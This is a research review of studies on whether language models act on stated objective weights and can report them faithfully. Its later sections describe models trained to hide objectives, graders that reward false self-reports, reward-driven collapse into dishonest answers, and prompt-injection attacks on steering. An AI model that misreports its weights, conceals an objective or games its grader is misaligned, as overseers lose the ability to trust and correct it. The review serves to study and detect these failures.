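People often describe their priorities without numbers. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote 24 personas with different priorities and had language models adopt them in three games. In each game, players had to choose between their own payoff and a shared good, such as a common resource that runs out if everyone takes too much.

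The researchers then inferred how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. A player who takes too much may be selfish or may not plan ahead, so the researchers also estimated short-sightedness, a tendency to repeat earlier moves, and random lapses. The inferred priorities broadly matched the personas, but how closely they matched varied by model, game and type of priority. The models apparently identified roughly what mattered most but did not turn it into a stable set of weights.

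Established tests of economic preferences did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict behaviour in the others. An evaluator who wants to know the weights a model actually uses should therefore observe it making decisions like those it will face in deployment.

An instruction can also improve a model's choices without bringing its weights closer to the intended ones. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. They inferred how heavily each model weighed attributes such as clarity and correctness, then compared those weights with target weights, the ones that best predicted a set of reference labels. When the prompt listed the six most important attributes, Qwen3.5-4B agreed with the labels more often, but the weights inferred from its choices became less similar to the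 target weights. The prompt gave no numbers, so it left the weighting to the model.

Cao and colleagues got better results when they asked the model to compare the answers on one attribute at a time, then used a formula rather than the model to combine those judgments, with weights fitted to the labels. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% across 21 models, and every model improved. A developer could use a similar formula to apply an 80/20 weighting exactly when choosing between finished answers, though the model would still have to write at least one answer that suits those weights.

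How strongly a text expresses a value is also hard to measure. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate this on a scale from −10 to 10. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Rewording the question changed a rating by 3.6 points on average. When the models ranked texts against each other instead, these figures fell to 29% and 2.3 points. The researchers also asked ten models to express values at set strengths, and the ranking method showed that they responded unevenly. A single rating from a language model is thus a weak test of whether another model followed an instruction to care "slightly more" about something.

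### When a trained default overrides the request

A model may understand a request and still fall back on what its training favoured. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* using six cultural disagreements. For each disagreement, they trained one copy of each model to prefer one side and another copy to prefer the other. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible.

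The table shows Llama 3.1's results on questions it hadn't trained on, averaged over the twelve copies. The model counted as following instructions on a question if it chose the planned trip when told to value predictability and the flexible one when told to value freedom. It counted as recognizing the answers if it identified which one matched each description.

| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Recognizes both answers | Follows both instructions |
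|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 94% | 95% |

One-sided training therefore changed the model's default and nearly eliminated its ability to choose the other side on request. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same decline, as did models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions under the weakest training pressure, but on fewer than 25% under the strongest.

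The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 on preferences from simulated groups that disagreed. Under the strongest pressure, the model trained on a 75/25 split chose the majority's side 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous preferences (92%). Training a model on two views in a 75/25 proportion therefore doesn't necessarily make it weigh them in that proportion.

Dierking and colleagues distinguish models that can't identify the requested answer from those that can but won't give it. They conclude that most of the failures occurred because models couldn't identify the answer, since the ability to identify it and obedience fell and recovered together.

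The recognition questions would be a poor test of that distinction if the trained habit also affected the model's answers to them. They use the same two-option format as the training, so a model that has learned to pick the trained side may pick it regardless of the question. Its free-form answers suggest that it could still identify the other side. At a late stage of training, Llama 3.1 almost never chose the opposing option when told to, but its written answers still leaned toward that side, averaging 4.89 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the instruction.

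A second experiment, using survey questions that divide political and religious groups, also weakens the link between recognition and following instructions. After one-sided training, recognition rose from 13% to 33% on the political questions, while the share on which the model followed both instructions fell from 46% to 31%. Recognition training again improved both, raising recognition to 64% and following to 66%. But the questions used in recognition training closely resemble the instructions, so the training may have taught the model to read such prompts more carefully.

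### Telling the causes apart

A model may fail to follow "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" because it doesn't understand the numbers, because it can't produce the right trade-off, or because a trained default overrides the request, and each cause needs a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the numbers | Show the model two finished answers and ask which better suits 80/20, then repeat with "four times as important" | It chooses wrongly, or its choice depends on the wording |
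| Can't produce the trade-off | Generate many answers at the same weights and score them all | None comes close to the best achievable score |
| Default overrides the request | Give the same weights before and after the training that created the default | It still chooses correctly between finished answers, but now writes the default one |

The chatbot in this example can refuse, answer in full or answer with care. With weights of 80/20, refusing scores 0.8 and a careful answer scores 0.6. If the chatbot correctly picks the refusal when shown both responses but writes careful answers itself, it has probably understood the numbers. The evaluator should let it explain its choice in its own words, since a trained habit can distort multiple-choice answers.

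Failing to find a good answer among many attempts is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than finding one. In the rewriting study, the trained model's average error was 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the untrained model's best of 128 attempts. Training can therefore bring out abilities that don't appear even in a large sample.

### A control channel separate from the text

If a default or a later instruction can override a request in the prompt, one remedy is to put the request outside the prompt, as *Steerable by Design* does from the start of training. The researchers divided documents into segments and used an interpretability tool to label the concepts in each. A separate encoder received some of the upcoming segment's labels, which the main network used to help predict the segment's text. The main network can read from the encoder but can't write to it, so words in the conversation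 can't directly change the request.

The labels contain information about text the model hasn't seen yet, so reading them improves its predictions. The researchers also spliced unrelated segments together, which made the preceding text less useful and the labels more useful. In ordinary use, the model predicts its own labels for the next segment, and a user steers it by changing them.

The researchers tested the channel by having another model extend the user's instruction with text meant to remove a requested concept from the answer. The table shows how much of the original concept score remained.

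| Model | Where the request enters | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Prompt | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompt | 26% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained on prompts that request concepts | Prompt | 85% |
| Mancelle-3B, the new model | Separate channel | 92% |

Training Pythia to follow such prompts gave it most of the same protection, but Mancelle's advantage grew under stronger attacks. When the attacker could optimize the added input using the model's gradients, Pythia kept at most 42% of its score and Mancelle kept at least 81%. A smaller version of Mancelle also beat a model of similar size trained on the same data without the channel, which is good evidence that the channel itself caused the advantage. After the attacks, the smaller Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, and the other model scored at most 0.83.

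The protection is limited, since attacks that changed Mancelle's internal activations weakened its steering about as much as they weakened other methods. Mancelle scored slightly lower than Pythia on a broad knowledge test (35.0% versus 38.6%), which the researchers attribute to repeating the training data almost ten times.

Users can vary how strongly each concept in the channel applies, but the experiments didn't test whether the model could trade off two objectives at stated weights. They also didn't put Mancelle through one-sided training like that in Dierking and colleagues' study. Such training could teach the main network to ignore the channel, just as a network can learn to ignore weights that enter through its parameters.

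## Can a model accurately report the weights it acts on?

Some language models can report the objective weights behind their choices fairly accurately without having been told them. Others choose just as well but give useless or misleading reports. The detailed evidence all comes from models that learned their weights from example choices rather than from a prompt, so it applies only indirectly to models that receive weights as input.

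### Working out weights from choices

The basic method comes from research on human judgement, where it is called policy capturing. Researchers ask a person to judge many objects, estimate from the judgements how heavily the person weighs each feature, and compare those estimates with the weights the person reports. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes the results by describing people's insight into their own weights as real but partial, and dependent on how researchers measure it.

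Plunkett and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each of the 100 imaginary people makes one kind of choice, always between two options that differ on the same five attributes. The weights are random numbers between −100 and 100. The invented example below shows how one training choice works. The condo columns show where each value falls between the lowest and highest possible values.

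| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B | A minus B | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −30 |
| Ceiling height | −80 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 20 |
| Natural light | 40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Quiet | 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Walkability | 70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −14 |

The last column adds up to −12, so Macbeth chooses B. Someone who valued all five attributes equally would choose A. The training example contains only the two condos and the answer "B".

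After training, each model made 50 new choices for each person, every one in a separate conversation. The logistic regression that recovers the used weights assumes, in its simplest form, that

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅)))

where each d is a difference like those in the "A minus B" column and each b is a used weight. A single choice of B shows only that the sum in brackets is probably negative, and many sets of weights would explain that. Fifty choices between different condos narrow the possibilities considerably. They reveal the relative sizes of the weights, but the overall size of the estimates depends on how consistently the model chooses. Doubling all of Macbeth's weights would not change any of his choices.

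To get the reported weights, the researchers opened a new conversation, showed the model two options and asked it to rate how heavily it weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100. They told it not to give its decision, so the conversation contained none of its own choices. They averaged the answers to ten such prompts for each person.

### How accurate the reports were

The table shows how closely different reports matched the used weights, measured by correlation.

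| Reports compared with used weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model, asked about the same people | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the model already had, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the model already had, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second row controls for guessing. If common sense about condos were enough to produce the reports, the original models should have done about as well as the trained ones. The original models did much worse, so the trained models must have learned something about these particular preferences.

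With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the used weights. But even a well-informed model might not get close to 1. The used weights correlated with the target weights behind the training choices at only 0.84 and 0.87, so a model that knew its targets and reported them exactly would have scored no higher than that for faithfulness. Fifty choices also give imprecise estimates of five weights, which lowers the correlation further.

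To train the models to report their weights, Plunkett and colleagues showed each model the correct weights for 50 of the people and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the groups and repeated this. They deliberately treated the target weights as correct, rather than the weights the model actually used. A model's departures from its targets probably reflect ordinary biases, such as favoring larger condos, and the researchers didn't want the model to improve merely by learning to report those biases. The resulting correlations of about 0.75 are close to the highest they cite for people, about 0.80.

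The last two rows test preferences that the experiment hadn't taught. The models made choices for 100 new people, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean, using their existing ideas of what each person would like. Training on reports helped here too, which suggests the models had learned more than the answers for particular characters. But common sense could produce both the choices and the reports in this test, and the original model is no longer a useful control. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. The prompt doesn't explain what a negative number means, so a model without this training might give noise a weight of 80 because noise matters a lot, while the regression gives it −80 because noise is bad.

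### What a high correlation can miss

Correlation does not detect errors of scale. Suppose a chatbot always reports weights halfway between the ones it uses and 50/50, so it reports 65/35 when it uses 80/20. Its reports would correlate perfectly with its behaviour but still mislead anyone who took the numbers literally. For objective weights, an evaluator should also measure the average gap between reported and used weights.

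A report can also be accurate about every listed attribute and omit an influence that isn't listed. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared the reasons several language models gave for choosing hotels with how much each attribute affected their choices. The rankings matched moderately well, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list of options accounted for 4.1% of the measured importance and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model mentioned brand in up to 55% of its reasons, though brand accounted for only 2.0% of the importance. Similarly, a chatbot could correctly describe how it balances helpfulness and harmlessness but not mention that it favours long answers.

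A low correlation doesn't necessarily show poor self-knowledge either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* notes that it can also result from inconsistent judgements, or from features that the researcher measures differently from how the judge perceives them. The answer options also affect the correlation. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 language models compare 16 values in the abstract and then decide dilemmas in which those values conflicted. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two resulting rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract comparisons. Apparently, when the model had to choose, its stated ranking included many preferences it barely had. When the models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many of the correlations fell to around zero, because too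 few clear choices remained.

### Models that choose well and report badly

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models, which let them save copies during training and inspect the models' internals. They trained adapters for Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on choices only. All five learned to choose well, and the weights they used correlated with the target weights at about 0.9. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences accurately.

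The researchers then tuned the training settings for the 32B model and compared two saved copies. In the earlier copy, the weights the model used already matched the targets at 0.82, but its reports matched the weights it used at only 0.25. In the later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports improved much more than the choices did, though the training never included a report. A developer who tested only the choices would have found the two copies fairly similar.

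The 0.83 is probably a favourable result, because the researchers tried 15 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best average of choice accuracy and report faithfulness. In a similar search with Gemma 4, some runs of the 31B model scored at least 0.9 for choice accuracy and 0.8 for report faithfulness, but the other runs with equally good choices had faithfulness of 0.3 or less. Gemma also didn't show the same delay. Within a run, faithfulness either rose along with choice accuracy or stayed low. Size therefore seems to help, but a large model that chooses well may still report badly, depending on how it was trained.

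The 4B and 8B models ended up with negative faithfulness, meaning that on average they reported lower weights for the attributes they weighed more heavily. A user would have done better to ignore the reports. Before this training, the reports had been somewhat more accurate than chance, probably because common sense guided both the models' choices and their reports. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the reversal is related to where in the network the new preferences end up.

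### Why the location of a preference may matter

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. If the parts that put information into words are in the middle of the stack, a preference stored near the end could still affect a choice between A and B but would come too late to affect what the model reports. Removing adapter layers one after another gave the first hint that this happens. In the 32B model, the learned behaviour depended on layers five or six places earlier in the faithful copy than in the unfaithful one.

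Atkinson and colleagues tested the idea on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, whose reports are poor when training can change every layer. They trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. These models still chose well, with correlations of at least 0.75, and their reports were much more faithful than those of models with more trainable layers.

Restricting training to early layers also leaves fewer parameters to train, which might have been the real cause. To test this, the researchers trained only the later layers. Faithfulness was about zero when they froze the first 20 or more layers, and negative when they froze only the first 5, 10 or 15. This makes location a much better explanation than the number of parameters. The result doesn't explain why ordinary training sometimes moves preferences to earlier layers without any reward for accurate reports.

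Letting a model reason before it answers may also avoid the problem. The researchers retested the saved copies of the 32B model with reasoning mode on, and faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, without the early collapse. This was a single run, and the training itself did not use reasoning.

### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

If a model chooses and reports using the same stored preference, the same parts of the network should matter for both tasks. Atkinson and colleagues turned this into a test that doesn't require anyone to read the report:

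1. They trained a small extra adapter for one new character on top of the early, unfaithful copy of the 32B model, and another with the same data on top of the later, faithful copy. They made 32 such pairs.
2. They raised each small adapter from zero to full strength in steps and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices and once for reports.
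3. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. It is 1 when the same parts matter in the same proportions and about 0 when the lists are unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, layer 38 was the most important for both reports and choices. In the unfaithful ones, the most important layer was layer 38 for reports but layer 49 for choices.

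These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also checked them by intervening. They kept only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that they share more parts between choosing and reporting.

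It is weaker evidence that the sharing makes the reports faithful. Every faithful model was built on the later copy and every unfaithful one on the earlier copy, so longer training could have increased both sharing and faithfulness without one causing the other. A further experiment avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the early copy, which reports some characters' preferences better than others'. Similarity and faithfulness were correlated there too, but only at 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

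The test also can't establish whether an individual model's report is faithful. Scores varied widely within each group and overlapped between them, and the researchers say that low similarity is not strong evidence of an unfaithful report. A model with low similarity might have learned the right answer by a separate route.

### Stored facts about the self

The main objection to calling these reports introspection is that the model could be recalling a separately learned fact without using whatever makes its choices. While learning to choose low-ceilinged condos for Macbeth, it may also learn that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and it could recall this when someone asks about the weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* calls the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but argues that it leaves this possibility open, as Plunkett and colleagues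 also say.

Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the general problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when an intervention changes a model's internal state and also produces an accurate report of that state, but the report doesn't depend on the state. They compare it to a person who has read that people judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, and correctly says "I do that too" without having noticed it happening.

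The difference matters for objective weights because a stored fact is accurate only while the behaviour stays the same. Suppose a chatbot has learned that it puts 80% of the weight on harmlessness, and later training shifts its choices to 50/50. Its report should shift too if it depends on the process that makes the choices, but the chatbot may go on saying 80/20 if the report depends on a separate stored fact. If a dial changes the weights for every user, no single stored fact could be right at all settings.

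Some evidence suggests that a model's description of its own habit is not a completely separate fact from the habit itself. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), cites an experiment that made a model risk-seeking using only a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its internal activity. The model could still describe itself as risk-seeking. Lindsey takes this to mean that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. A single vector leaves little room to store a habit and a description of it separately. But if the vector represents "risk", it could push the model towards both risky choices and the word "risk-seeking" without any self-observation.

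The internal test by Atkinson and colleagues has a similar limit. Its results make it less likely that the faithful models store two unrelated copies of a preference, one for choosing and one for reporting, but they can't rule out a single stored preference that both tasks use. The report would then depend on the same thing as the choice, which Atkinson and colleagues require for introspection, along with accuracy. The earlier paper *Can LLMs Introspect?* sets a higher standard by requiring the model to have an internal representation of its own processing. Sharing parts between the two tasks doesn't meet that standard, because a network can use the same information for both without representing either one.

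Part of this disagreement is about what the word "introspection" means. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) counts even static self-knowledge, such as knowing that one is bad at names, as a kind of introspection. Someone who only wants to rely on reported weights can accept the lower standard, provided the report changes whenever the weights the model acts on change. Researchers can check this by altering those weights without training the model on anything that describes them, then asking it again.

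### When the weights are in the prompt

No published experiment appears to have put objective weights in a model's prompt, measured the weights its choices revealed, and asked it to report them. The results above can't substitute for such an experiment, because each character's weights stayed fixed, while a prompted model must act on new weights in each conversation and can report them by copying from the prompt.

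*The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Gupta gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, numerical weights for a customer's preferences and asked them to choose among four products, such as hotels or cloud plans. Mini chose the best product 73% of the time and Nano 56%. In a follow-up, Gupta showed the models the same kinds of weights without the products and asked which weight was largest. Both answered correctly all 1,200 times.

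This is consistent with a model that copies its weights perfectly and applies them imperfectly, but doesn't prove it. The follow-up repeated only 12 different prompts, and Gupta notes that a simple program could have read off the answers. The study also never estimated the weights the models used. A model may have weighed the attributes correctly and made an arithmetic error. Most wrong choices can't have been much worse than the right ones, because the average loss was about 0.02 for Mini and 0.06 for Nano on a scale from 0 to 1.

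Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values in its prompt and gave it the dilemmas again. A few models' choices moved closer to the ranking, but many moved further away, including those of all the Claude models tested. So a model's choices don't reliably follow its own stated priorities, even when those priorities are in the prompt. The researchers didn't ask the models to describe their priorities again afterwards, and the rankings contained no numerical weights.

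An experiment could distinguish self-knowledge from copying the prompt only when the model acts on different weights from those it was given. If a model is told "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" but its choices fit 60/40, a report of 80/20 is probably copied from the prompt, while a report of 60/40 would suggest that the model knows something about its own behaviour. The experimenter would need many such cases with randomly drawn weights, since a model that always reports 60/40 would sometimes be right by chance.

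LambdaMix would allow a cleaner test because its prompt contains no weights for the model to copy. The experimenter could set the mixture at random, estimate the weights the model acts on from one set of conversations, and ask the model to report them in another. Some settings should be ones that training never sampled, so the model can't have learned a description of how it behaves under them.

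## Could a model learn to misreport its weights deliberately?

A model could probably learn to misreport its objective weights, because some ways of grading its reports would reward inaccurate ones. It is harder to tell whether the model would be deceiving anyone. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to misstate numerical weights, so the evidence comes from models that hide other objectives or misdescribe their values.

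### Error, repetition and deception

Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to put 90% of the weight on harmlessness. Its choices fit a weight of 50%, but it reports 90%. The chatbot may simply be wrong about itself, or training may have taught it to repeat the approved weight whatever drives its choices. It is deceiving the listener only if it reports 90% in order to make the listener believe that figure.

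Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a similar distinction between conditioned and tactical deception, using categories from research on animals. An opossum playing dead by instinct is conditioned deception, while a poker player bluffing because of what the opponent will believe is tactical. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be doing either, so they suggest watching how it responds to a clearly sceptical owner. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

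An evaluator can test a chatbot in the same way, by changing the situation and seeing whether the report changes.

| Change | Error | Repetition | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer now approves of 70/30, but the choices still fit 50/50 | No consistent change | Reports 70/30 | Probably reports 70/30 |
| The chatbot learns that the listener has already measured its choices | No change | Still reports the approved weights | May switch to 50/50 |
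| A neutral question asks which of two answers it would give | Often predicts wrongly | May predict correctly | Can predict correctly |

No single result would show whether a model misreports its weights deliberately. Training could teach a chatbot to report accurately whenever a prompt mentions measurement, which would also be a reflex, so the evaluator would need to test it in many different situations. Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be sincere.

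The last row matters because, on a common definition, a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively. For most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

They then trained 13 models and looked for the hidden belief in tasks that didn't ask about it. For example, some of the models assume that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. When translating "I was very pleased" into French, one of them used the feminine form. On new tasks where gender mattered only indirectly, models of this kind showed the trained assumption in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model. This suggests that they had learned the assumption as well as the denial.

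Three lie detectors that use a model's activations or answer probabilities had median accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had been told to lie. A language model that read the trained models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

### When grading rewards a false report

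Training can teach a model to repeat the instructed weights in its reports without any intention to deceive. Suppose the instructed weights are 90/10. The grader can't see the weights the model actually used, so it gives a report one point for matching the instructed ones. The table compares this with two other ways of grading.

| Acts on | Reports | Report is | Graded against instructed weights | Graded against used weights | Graded against used weights, plus a point for following |
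|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90/10 | True | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | False | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50/50 | 90/10 | False | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | True | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first method, a chatbot that acts on 50/50 but reports the instructed 90/10 gets the same score as one that follows its weights and reports them correctly. A chatbot that correctly reports using 50/50 gets nothing. The easiest way to get full marks is therefore to copy the weights from the instruction into the report.

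Grading the report against the weights the chatbot used rewards honesty, but not following the instruction. The last column therefore adds a separate point for following it, which the grader awards based on the chatbot's choices, not its report. A chatbot that has acted on 50/50 weights gets 1 point for admitting it and 0 for hiding it.

A chatbot that copies the instructed weights into its report can still earn almost as much reward as one that honestly reports the weights it used. If the chatbot follows the instructed weights 95% of the time, copying them earns 95% of the reward for reporting. Training gives little reward for telling the instructed and used weights apart unless they differ in many cases.

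Estimating the weights a model used also requires observing many of its choices, so a developer might check only a share q of the reports and grade the rest against the instructed weights. If the chatbot that acted on 50/50 falsely reports the instructed weights, it then earns 1 − q on average, while a true report earns q. The true report earns more only if the developer checks more than half the reports. If unchecked reports earn nothing, a false report always earns nothing and a true one still earns q on average, so honesty earns more at any rate of checking above zero.

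Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar incentive. In one task, they asked models whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned b, without any check. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. For a buggy program, honesty pays more on average when

p × r > b

where p is the chance that the model's counterexample works. They tested seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and maths problems. No run that started above this threshold ended in collapse, meaning honest answers on 20% of the relevant items or fewer. Runs well below it generally collapsed, but some just below survived because the models got better at earning the honest reward.

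When the reward for the honest answer was too high, with p × r at three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A grader that rewards admissions of failure too heavily might likewise get false admissions.

After the model's honesty fell sharply on one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier could still predict the right answer from its activations. The model therefore probably didn't give those false answers out of ignorance, but the result doesn't show that it intended to mislead.

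For objective weights, p would be the chance that the grader confirms a true admission, so a noisy estimate of the weights the model used would reduce the expected reward for honesty. A language model as the grader could make this worse. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), Qwen 72B compared reports with a verified record. It identified every lying reporter, but in the simplest honest case, where the record agreed with the report, it cleared the reporter only 62% of the time.

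Even with an accurate grader, a model may misreport its weights if it benefits from the report in some other way. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) describes a reporter that maximizes an accuracy score plus γ times some other benefit from its report. Suppose the accuracy score is minus the squared error in the reported harmlessness weight, and the other benefit equals the reported weight. The best report is then the true weight plus γ/2. With γ = 0.2, a chatbot whose true harmlessness weight is 0.5 does best by reporting 0.6.

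The threat of a check can sometimes make checking unnecessary. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) proves that under one grading scheme, the only equilibrium is for every agent to report truthfully and for the grader to check nobody. The scheme compares the number of agents who report each level of competence with the true number at that level, and a developer would seldom have the equivalent figures for the weights that models actually use.

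A grader might be able to estimate the weights a model actually uses with less work by reading its activations. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, predicted whether a model would break a stated priority, such as harmlessness over helpfulness, before it began its answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored between 0.79 and 0.88, compared with about 0.7 for a classifier that read only the text. But the method predicts which value will take priority in a single answer, so a developer would still have to calibrate it against many choices to estimate a weighting like 80/20.

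### Audits of hidden objectives

In the closest experiments on concealment, researchers give a model an objective, train it not to confess, and ask auditors to find the objective. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that exploited flaws in reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

*AuditBench* has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Many readily disclosed their behaviour until the researchers trained them not to. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses each time. With ordinary conversation alone, its guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target model to continue, raised this to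 58.0%. Average success across tools also depended on how the models were trained, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest type to 22.2% for the hardest.

These models show that training can suppress a true self-report while leaving the behaviour in place, but they don't show that a model would learn to do this without training aimed at concealment. Finding a weight is also harder in one respect than finding a behaviour, because an auditor who discovers that a chatbot trades helpfulness against harmlessness still doesn't know whether the weights are 80/20 or 60/40.

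In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained a single adapter to make each copy describe what it had learned. With this adapter, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but the 58.0% reported in *AuditBench* would leave the adapter almost no lead.

With the adapter, a replica of the model built by Marks and colleagues reported 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. But it never reported the objective behind them, which was to score well with reward models. A chatbot might similarly report that it refuses many safe questions, but not how heavily it weighs harmlessness.

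### Training models to confess

Honesty about small things may carry over to larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with an objective in its prompt, such as booking flights on only one airline, and told it to keep that objective secret.

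The original model never admitted to a secret objective when asked directly. The trained model nearly always did, and it seldom confessed to one it didn't have. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false confessions and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

However, the trained model reported its secret instruction even when it had failed to follow it. If that instruction were about weights, the confession would only repeat the instruction and reveal nothing about the weights the model used.

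OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions deals more directly with the incentive. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes how Joglekar and colleagues trained models to write a confession after the main answer and rewarded its honesty separately from the task. The models rarely failed to admit misbehaviour. This resembles the last column of the grading table, where admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the behaviour. But the reward for an honest report of weights would be harder to calculate, because the weights a model actually uses show only across many answers, while misbehaviour often shows in one.

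Dietz and colleagues train a separate adapter to report honestly and switch it on only after the model has answered, so the training can't change the ordinary answers. They tested it on the same replica. Without the adapter, the model never reported exploiting a reward model's bias. With it, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited the bias and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. An ordinary Llama model flagged 46.1% of the exploiting answers, but it had no training in reviewing answers, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

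The written reviews are better evidence of inside knowledge because they often named the particular bias, which the researchers had invented and an outsider couldn't have known. Still, the replica had learned about the biases partly from documents, so it may have recognized their effects without observing its own decision. It also gave only a yes-or-no verdict on one answer, which is much less than an estimate of how heavily it weighs two objectives.

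### Poor self-knowledge or a learned answer?

The sceptical view is that most apparent misreporting comes from poor self-knowledge rather than deliberate deception. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

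Research on values suggests the same. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study in which different models stated nearly identical values but often acted inconsistently with them. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), ten models showed different priorities in concrete conflicts than in abstract questionnaires. For the average value, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the same direction, compared with about 6.2 if each had shifted at random. This shared shift seems more likely to come from the questions than from ten models hiding their own priorities, though similar training could also have taught them all the same approved answers.

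Some models may have no settled priority to report. In the abstract comparisons by Mahajan and colleagues, models that could decline to choose between two values did so 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With that option, more capable models' stated rankings also tended to match their choices in forced dilemmas more closely.

The opposing view is that rewarding a model for its reports gives it an incentive to misreport whenever the grader can't check them. Ignorance alone doesn't explain why errors tend to flatter the model. Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that had learned to give reassuring answers about itself would do this even if it didn't know its true rates.

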